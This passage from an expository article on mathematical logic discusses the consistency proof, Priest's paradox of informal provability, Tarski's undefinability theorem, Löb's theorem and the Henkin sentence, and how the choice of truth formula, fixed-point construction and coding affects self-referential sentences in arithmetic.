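Wright adds a dilemma about the consistency proof. If the proof must give new grounds for confidence in F, none is available in general. If it may only make explicit what people already accept in taking the axioms as true, it cannot establish Dummett's conclusion that arithmetical truth goes beyond every systematic description. According to Gheorghiu, Dummett conceded the essential force of this objection to his original argument.

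Gheorghiu connects arithmetic with its consistency in a different way, through a relation of *support* in which the rules of inference fix the meanings of the arithmetical signs. A set of such rules supports a generalization about all numbers if it supports every instance, even when no finite proof covers them all. PA then supports Con(PA) and every instance of reflection. This result requires a language with no spare names, because support coincides with provability when there is an unlimited stock of unused names. It gives no independent reason to believe that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent theory supports every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency. Gheorghiu accepts that his result does not directly answer Wright.

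### Barring G as meaningless

Some readers thought Gödel's theorem was another paradox. Berto names Ludwig Wittgenstein, Ernst Zermelo, Chaïm Perelman and probably Bertrand Russell. If they were right, one might deny that G is meaningful, as some philosophers do of the liar sentence.

The Gödel sentence G is a formula of arithmetic, built from the same signs and by the same grammar as any other. Carrara and Martino (2020), in *A Note on Gödel, Priest and Naïve Proof*, point out that its truth conditions are well defined in arithmetical terms. G is true if no number has a certain property, and a calculation settles whether any given number has it. The liar sentence has no such independent truth conditions, because whether it is true depends only on its own truth value.

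Excluding G would not make F complete. F also cannot prove Con(F), the statement that F has no proof of 0 = 1. Con(F) is equivalent to G in F, but it does not refer to itself. Tanswell's *Saving Proof from Paradox* also mentions Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of numbers always reach 0, as a result that PA cannot prove.

### The paradox of informal proof

This defence relies on F being unable to prove reflection. But mathematicians ordinarily take a proof to establish that its conclusion is true. Let U be the sentence "This sentence is not provable", where "provable" means provable by any correct mathematical argument. If U is provable, then it is true, and so it is not provable. Hence U is not provable. This argument is itself a proof of U, so U is also provable, which is a contradiction.

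Carrara and Martino report that the philosopher Graham Priest defends both principles behind the argument. The first is reflection, which says that whatever is provable is true. Priest holds that this is part of the meaning of "proof" and is therefore itself provable. The second is the rule for passing from A to Prov(⌜A⌝), which he defends on the ground that proving A also proves that A is provable. The four-line derivation of a contradiction used these same two premises.

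John Myhill argued in 1960 that there is an informal notion of proof, and according to Horsten's *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (2005), Myhill asked how best to investigate it. Richard Montague established the general obstacle in 1963, when he proved that a system is inconsistent if it contains arithmetic and a predicate satisfying both principles for every sentence.

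Priest concludes that arithmetic contains true contradictions. He argues that we can recognise an informal proof when someone presents it, so the set of such proofs is decidable. By Church's thesis, which identifies mechanical procedures with what a Turing machine can do, some arithmetical formula β(x) then picks out exactly the informally provable sentences. The Gödel sentence for β would be an arithmetical sentence that is both provable and refutable. Shapiro's *Incompleteness and Inconsistency* sharpens the argument to avoid appealing to informal notions or Church's thesis.

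Carrara and Martino object that Church's thesis covers only mechanical procedures, and a mathematician's ability to recognise a proof may not be mechanical. Even if β exists, Priest needs to prove the Gödel sentence for β, which requires knowing that every sentence satisfying β is true. Knowing that informally provable sentences are true is enough only if one also knows that β picks out exactly those sentences. If nobody can know this, the Gödel sentence may be true and beyond all human proof, a possibility Gödel left open in a 1951 lecture. That would be surprising but not contradictory, so the existence of β alone does not make arithmetic inconsistent.

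Tanswell disputes the step from informal mathematics to a single formal system. Priest needs one system that contains every informal argument, since otherwise the proof of the Gödel sentence might not be in it. But mathematicians can formalize the same argument in many ways, some of their proofs use diagrams, and they work with rival logics. A system that combined all of these would include classical logic, in which any contradiction implies every statement.

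Jc Beall gives a shorter argument that takes U itself to be a sentence of informal mathematics. Tanswell replies that U is *about* mathematics without being part of it, like "Mathematics is traditionally done on blackboards." He acknowledges that this reply keeps the contradiction out of mathematics but doesn't solve the paradox.

A solution has to give up part of the derivation. *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* (2010) rejects axioms whose justification presupposes that all proofs are correct. Reflection is such an axiom, because it guarantees the correctness of all proofs, including those that use it. Without it, each proof can still establish its own conclusion, but there is no general proof that every proof does so. F is in the same position with regard to its own theorems.

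Myhill instead restricted the rule to arithmetical sentences. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) presents a paradox that this restriction does not prevent, and proposes a restriction based on where a premise comes from instead of on its form. In *Many-Valued Logic of Informal Provability*, Pawlowski and Urbaniak (2018) keep reflection but use a logic with more than two truth values, so ordinary classical reasoning about provability is no longer always available.

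One can also deny that there is a single notion of provability and index each use of the word, as in "provable in F". According to a letter in Inference, Priest answers that the real notion has no index, and that Gödel seems to use it when he relies on the truth of all provable sentences to find a true but unprovable one. Gödel's introductory sketch does rely on the truth of all provable sentences, but his published proof does not. To show that the G of the diagonal lemma is true, one needs to assume only that F is consistent and that Robinson's seven axioms are true, and neither assumption involves an unindexed notion of proof.

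## Tarski's theorem and sentences that assert their own truth or provability

Arithmetic can express provability in F, so F has a Gödel sentence. If arithmetic could also express truth, the diagonal lemma would give F a liar sentence. Tarski's theorem states that arithmetic cannot express truth.

### Why arithmetic cannot define truth

Suppose F has a formula Tr(x) that satisfies the whole T-schema, so that F proves Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A of its language. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬Tr(x), gives a sentence L with these consequences:

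1. F proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), by the lemma.
2. F proves Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, by the T-schema.
3. F therefore proves L ↔ ¬L, and is inconsistent.

So no consistent F has such a formula. Another version of the theorem, which concerns truth instead of what F proves, is that no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true arithmetical sentences. For any arithmetical formula Tr(x), there is a sentence L for which Robinson arithmetic proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), so this equivalence is true. Tr(x) is therefore true of L's Gödel number if and only if L is false, which means that Tr(x) misclassifies L.

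This is the reasoning of the liar paradox, but here it refutes the assumption that some arithmetical formula defines truth. In English it is hard to find a premise to give up, because the language already has the word "true" and the T-schema seems only to spell out its meaning. For any arithmetical formula proposed as a definition of truth, L is an ordinary arithmetical sentence on which the definition fails. If the proposed formula is Prov(x), then L is a Gödel sentence.

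Tarski's remedy was to separate the *object language*, whose truths we want to define, from the *metalanguage*, in which we define them. The metalanguage can define truth for arithmetic if it is richer than arithmetic. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023), for instance, gives a precise definition of arithmetical truth in ordinary mathematical terms before proving that no arithmetical formula can define it.

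The diagonal lemma also holds in the metalanguage, where it gives a sentence M equivalent to "M is not a true sentence of arithmetic". M contains the new expression for arithmetical truth, so it is not a sentence of arithmetic. M is therefore true, and there is no contradiction. The metalanguage cannot define truth for its own sentences, which would require an even richer language.

### Incompleteness from undefinability

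Tarski's theorem gives a short proof of incompleteness, which Gödel recalled as his starting point. Arithmetic can define provability in F but not truth, so if F is sound, it cannot prove every true sentence. The argument gives no example of a true sentence that F cannot prove, but it covers more systems than Gödel's published proof. Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, states the result for every sound theory whose theorems arithmetic can define, even if no machine can check its proofs. For example, suppose we add to PA every true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where P is checkable. No machine can list these axioms, but arithmetic can define them, so this system also cannot prove every true sentence.

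Salehi also proves that Tarski's theorem is equivalent to a version of the diagonal lemma in which D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) need only be true, rather than provable in F. This version follows from the theorem because ¬A(x) does not define truth, so D ↔ ¬A(⌜D⌝) is false for some sentence D, which makes D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) true. In *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022), he proves a similar equivalence for a weak version of the lemma in which F proves that at least one sentence on some finite list is a fixed point.

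In *From Tarski to Gödel*, Visser (2019) derives the second incompleteness theorem from Tarski's theorem without further self-reference. If PA proved its own consistency, one could construct a model of PA in which some arithmetical formula satisfies the whole T-schema, and Tarski's theorem rules this out.

### Henkin's question and Löb's theorem

The truth-teller asserts its own truth, so arithmetic cannot express it exactly. One can approximate it by replacing truth with provability, or by using a formula that defines truth for only some sentences.

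The first approximation is a *Henkin sentence*, a fixed point H of Prov(x), for which

F proves H ↔ Prov(⌜H⌝).

The American logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence H that expresses its own provability in F is provable or undecided. Neither answer is obviously wrong, because H is true if F proves it and false if F does not. A consistent F cannot refute H. If it did, it would prove ¬Prov(⌜H⌝), which implies that F is consistent because an inconsistent system proves everything. F would then prove its own consistency, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem.

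Martin Löb answered the question in 1955. *Löb's theorem* states that if F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, then F proves A. For a Henkin sentence, Prov(⌜H⌝) → H is one half of the equivalence that defines it, so F proves H.

To prove the theorem, suppose that F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → A to get a sentence C such that F proves

C ↔ (Prov(⌜C⌝) → A).

So C is equivalent to "if C is provable, then A". Using the three derivability conditions, F can prove each of the following:

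1. Prov(⌜C⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜C⌝) → A⌝). F proves that C implies Prov(⌜C⌝) → A, so by the first and third conditions it proves that if C is provable, this conditional is provable too.
2. Prov(⌜C⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜C⌝)⌝), by the second condition.
3. Prov(⌜C⌝) → Prov(⌜A⌝), by lines 1 and 2 and the third condition.
4. Prov(⌜C⌝) → A, by line 3 and the supposition.
5. C, because line 4 is equivalent to C.
6. Prov(⌜C⌝), by line 5 and the first condition.
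7. A, by lines 4 and 6.

The corresponding argument about truth is Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence such as "If this sentence is true, then A". The T-schema implies "if 'A' is true, then A" for every sentence A, so the argument would prove every sentence. The provability version proves A only if F proves "if 'A' is provable, then A".

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0 = 1, since Con(F) is equivalent to reflection for that equation. Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. If F does not prove A, then F + ¬A is consistent, so it does not prove its own consistency. That consistency is equivalent to ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), so F + ¬A does not prove ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), and therefore F does not prove Prov(⌜A⌝) → A.

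Löb credited the general theorem to an anonymous referee, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was Henkin himself.

By Löb's theorem, every fixed point of Prov(x) is provable in F, so F proves that these fixed points are equivalent to one another and to 0 = 0. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, object to using this equivalence to justify speaking of "the" Henkin sentence. By the same standard, they point out, one could speak of "the theorem of Peano arithmetic", since all its theorems are provably equivalent.

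### Truth for sentences of limited complexity

The second approximation keeps truth but restricts it to certain sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out a single truth formula for all of arithmetic, but each level of complexity has its own. *Varieties of truth definitions* (2023) describes a standard sequence of such formulas, in which the n-th defines truth for formulas of logical depth at most n.

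One can also measure complexity by quantifiers. A Σ₁ sentence has the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property", and a Π₁ sentence has the form "every number has such-and-such a checkable property". Σ₂ sentences begin "there is an x such that for every y", Π₂ sentences begin "for every x there is a y", and higher levels add further alternations. For each n from 1 upwards, there is a Σₙ formula Trₙ(x) such that PA proves

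Trₙ(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every Σₙ sentence A.

These formulas do not lead to a contradiction. The negation of a Σₙ formula is equivalent to a Πₙ formula, so the liar sentence built from ¬Trₙ(x) is a Πₙ sentence, and the restricted T-schema does not apply to it. The truth-teller built from Trₙ(x) is a Σₙ sentence, so the schema applies to it, but it gives only the equivalence between the truth-teller and the statement that it is true, which the diagonal lemma already gives.

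The lemma therefore doesn't settle whether the truth-teller is provable. Every Σₙ sentence is a fixed point of Trₙ(x), including 0 = 0, which PA proves, and 0 = 1, which PA refutes. All fixed points of Prov(x) are provable, so we could ignore the differences between them, but whether a truth-teller is provable depends on which fixed point of Trₙ(x) we choose.

Halbach and Visser (2014), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic II*, study how the result depends on the coding, the formula that expresses truth and the construction of the fixed point. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, states that for the most natural choices, PA refutes the Σₙ truth-teller and proves the Πₙ truth-teller.

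The Σ₁ case shows how a sentence with so little content can be refutable. A natural formula for Σ₁ truth states that some number y codes both a *witness* for the sentence, which is a number with the property in question, and a calculation that checks it. This y is larger than the witness it codes. The truth-teller states that some y codes a witness for the truth-teller itself. If there were such numbers, the smallest would code a witness that is a smaller number of the same kind, a contradiction. PA can carry out this argument by induction, so it refutes the truth-teller. The Π₁ truth-teller states that it has no counterexample. By the same reasoning there is no smallest counterexample and hence none at all, so PA proves the sentence.

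A different formula for Σ₁ truth can reverse the result. Halbach cites an observation by Vann McGee about IΣ₁, which is PA with induction restricted to Σ₁ formulas. Let Prov₁(x) express provability in IΣ₁. For each Σ₁ sentence A, PA proves Prov₁(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, because IΣ₁ can prove any true Σ₁ sentence by checking a witness, and PA proves reflection for IΣ₁. Prov₁(x) therefore serves as a definition of Σ₁ truth. The truth-teller built from Prov₁(x) is also a Henkin sentence for IΣ₁, so IΣ₁ proves it by Löb's theorem.

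PA thus proves that the two truth formulas agree on each Σ₁ sentence, but it refutes the truth-teller built from one and proves the truth-teller built from the other. This is possible because the truth-tellers are different sentences, each containing its own truth formula.

### Accidental self-reference

The result can also depend on how the fixed point is constructed, even when the formula stays the same. To study this, we have to exclude fixed points such as 0 = 0, which do not refer to themselves. Halbach suspects that Henkin and the logician Georg Kreisel implicitly agreed on a stricter condition in the 1950s. By the *Kreisel–Henkin criterion*, a sentence ascribes to itself the property expressed by A(x) if it has the form A(t), where t is a term without variables whose value is the Gödel number of A(t). The sentence A(diag(k)), which uses a function sign for diagonalization, meets this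 criterion.

Kreisel replied to Henkin in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula for provability. He required only that F prove Prov(⌜A⌝) exactly when it proves A, which is weaker than Löb's later conditions. A simplified version of his example, due to Henkin, gives a refutable Henkin sentence:

1. Apply the standard diagonal construction to x ≠ x ∧ Prov(x). This gives a term t whose value is the Gödel number of t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t).
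2. Let Prov′(x) be the formula x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x).
3. Putting t for x in Prov′(x) gives t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t), and the value of t is this sentence's own Gödel number. By the Kreisel–Henkin criterion, Prov′(t) therefore ascribes provability to itself.
4. F refutes Prov′(t), because F proves t = t.

The new formula meets Kreisel's requirement whenever Prov(x) does, because the two formulas differ at most on the sentence t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t), which a consistent F does not prove. But Prov′(x) cannot satisfy all three derivability conditions, since Löb's theorem would then make Prov′(t) provable.

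Critics have usually objected to Kreisel's artificial formula, but Halbach notes that the choice of t also matters. If we apply the standard diagonal construction to Prov′(x) itself, we get a different term s and a Henkin sentence Prov′(s). F proves s ≠ t, so it proves that Prov′(s) is equivalent to Prov(s). Prov′(s) is therefore a fixed point of the ordinary formula Prov(x), so F proves Prov′(s) by Löb's theorem. Both Prov′(s) and Prov′(t) meet the Kreisel–Henkin criterion for the same formula, yet F proves Prov′(s) and refutes Prov′(t). Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, therefore treat the construction of the fixed point as a separate choice even for provability.

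Halbach gives a simpler example of the same problem. Let (A) be the sentence "(A) = (A)" and let (B) be the sentence "(B) = (A)". Both seem to ascribe to themselves the property of being identical with (A), but (A) is true and (B) is false. The sentence (A) contains its own name twice, so we can also read it as ascribing self-identity to itself. Grabmayr and colleagues show that this ambiguity is general. If a formula contains its variable n times and we replace every occurrence with a self-referring term, the resulting sentence meets the criterion for up to 2ⁿ − 1 different formulas. Kreisel's example relies on this ambiguity, since t comes from the contradictory formula x ≠ x ∧ Prov(x) but the resulting sentence also meets the criterion for Prov′(x).

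They propose two conditions to exclude such accidents. The first, *uniformity*, requires a single method that produces the self-referring term for every formula. The method may use only basic operations, such as substituting a term into a formula or forming the numeral of a formula's Gödel number, and cannot make an exception for a particular formula. Gödel's construction is uniform, but one that returns t for Prov′(x) is not.

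Even a uniform method can give a refutable Henkin sentence if the coding is contrived. Grabmayr and colleagues show this by constructing a numbering in which a provability formula contains its own name. They therefore require, as a second condition, that naming be *well-founded*. An expression may contain the name of a second expression, which may contain the name of a third, but every such chain must end. Ordinary quotation has this property because a quotation is longer than what it quotes.

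The two conditions together exclude Kreisel's example. A term that a uniform method produces for A(x) must name, directly or through a chain of names, an expression containing some sentence or formula A(s). If the term already occurred in A(x), it would also occur in A(s), and the chain of names would lead back to the term.

The second condition also excludes some systematic constructions. Kripke's numbering treats every formula alike, but it is excluded because it lets a sentence contain the numeral of its own Gödel number, which makes naming circular. Grabmayr and colleagues defend the condition by comparing codes to quotations. This comparison is less persuasive to someone who, like Kripke, accepts that "Jack" can directly name the sentence "Jack is short".

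The conditions still allow some refutable Henkin sentences, because they do not restrict the formula for provability. Grabmayr and colleagues give the example f(x) ≠ 0 ∧ Prov(x), where f maps the Gödel number of this formula's Henkin sentence to 0 and leaves every other number unchanged. This Henkin sentence is refutable even with a standard coding and a uniform construction. Halbach also reports that Lavinia Picollo found a provability formula whose standard Henkin sentence is neither provable nor refutable.

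For provability, Löb's conditions exclude these formulas and make the choice of fixed point irrelevant. Halbach thinks it is much harder to say which choices are reasonable for truth-tellers, and he suggests that we should perhaps remain sceptical about whether arithmetic can fully represent self-reference.
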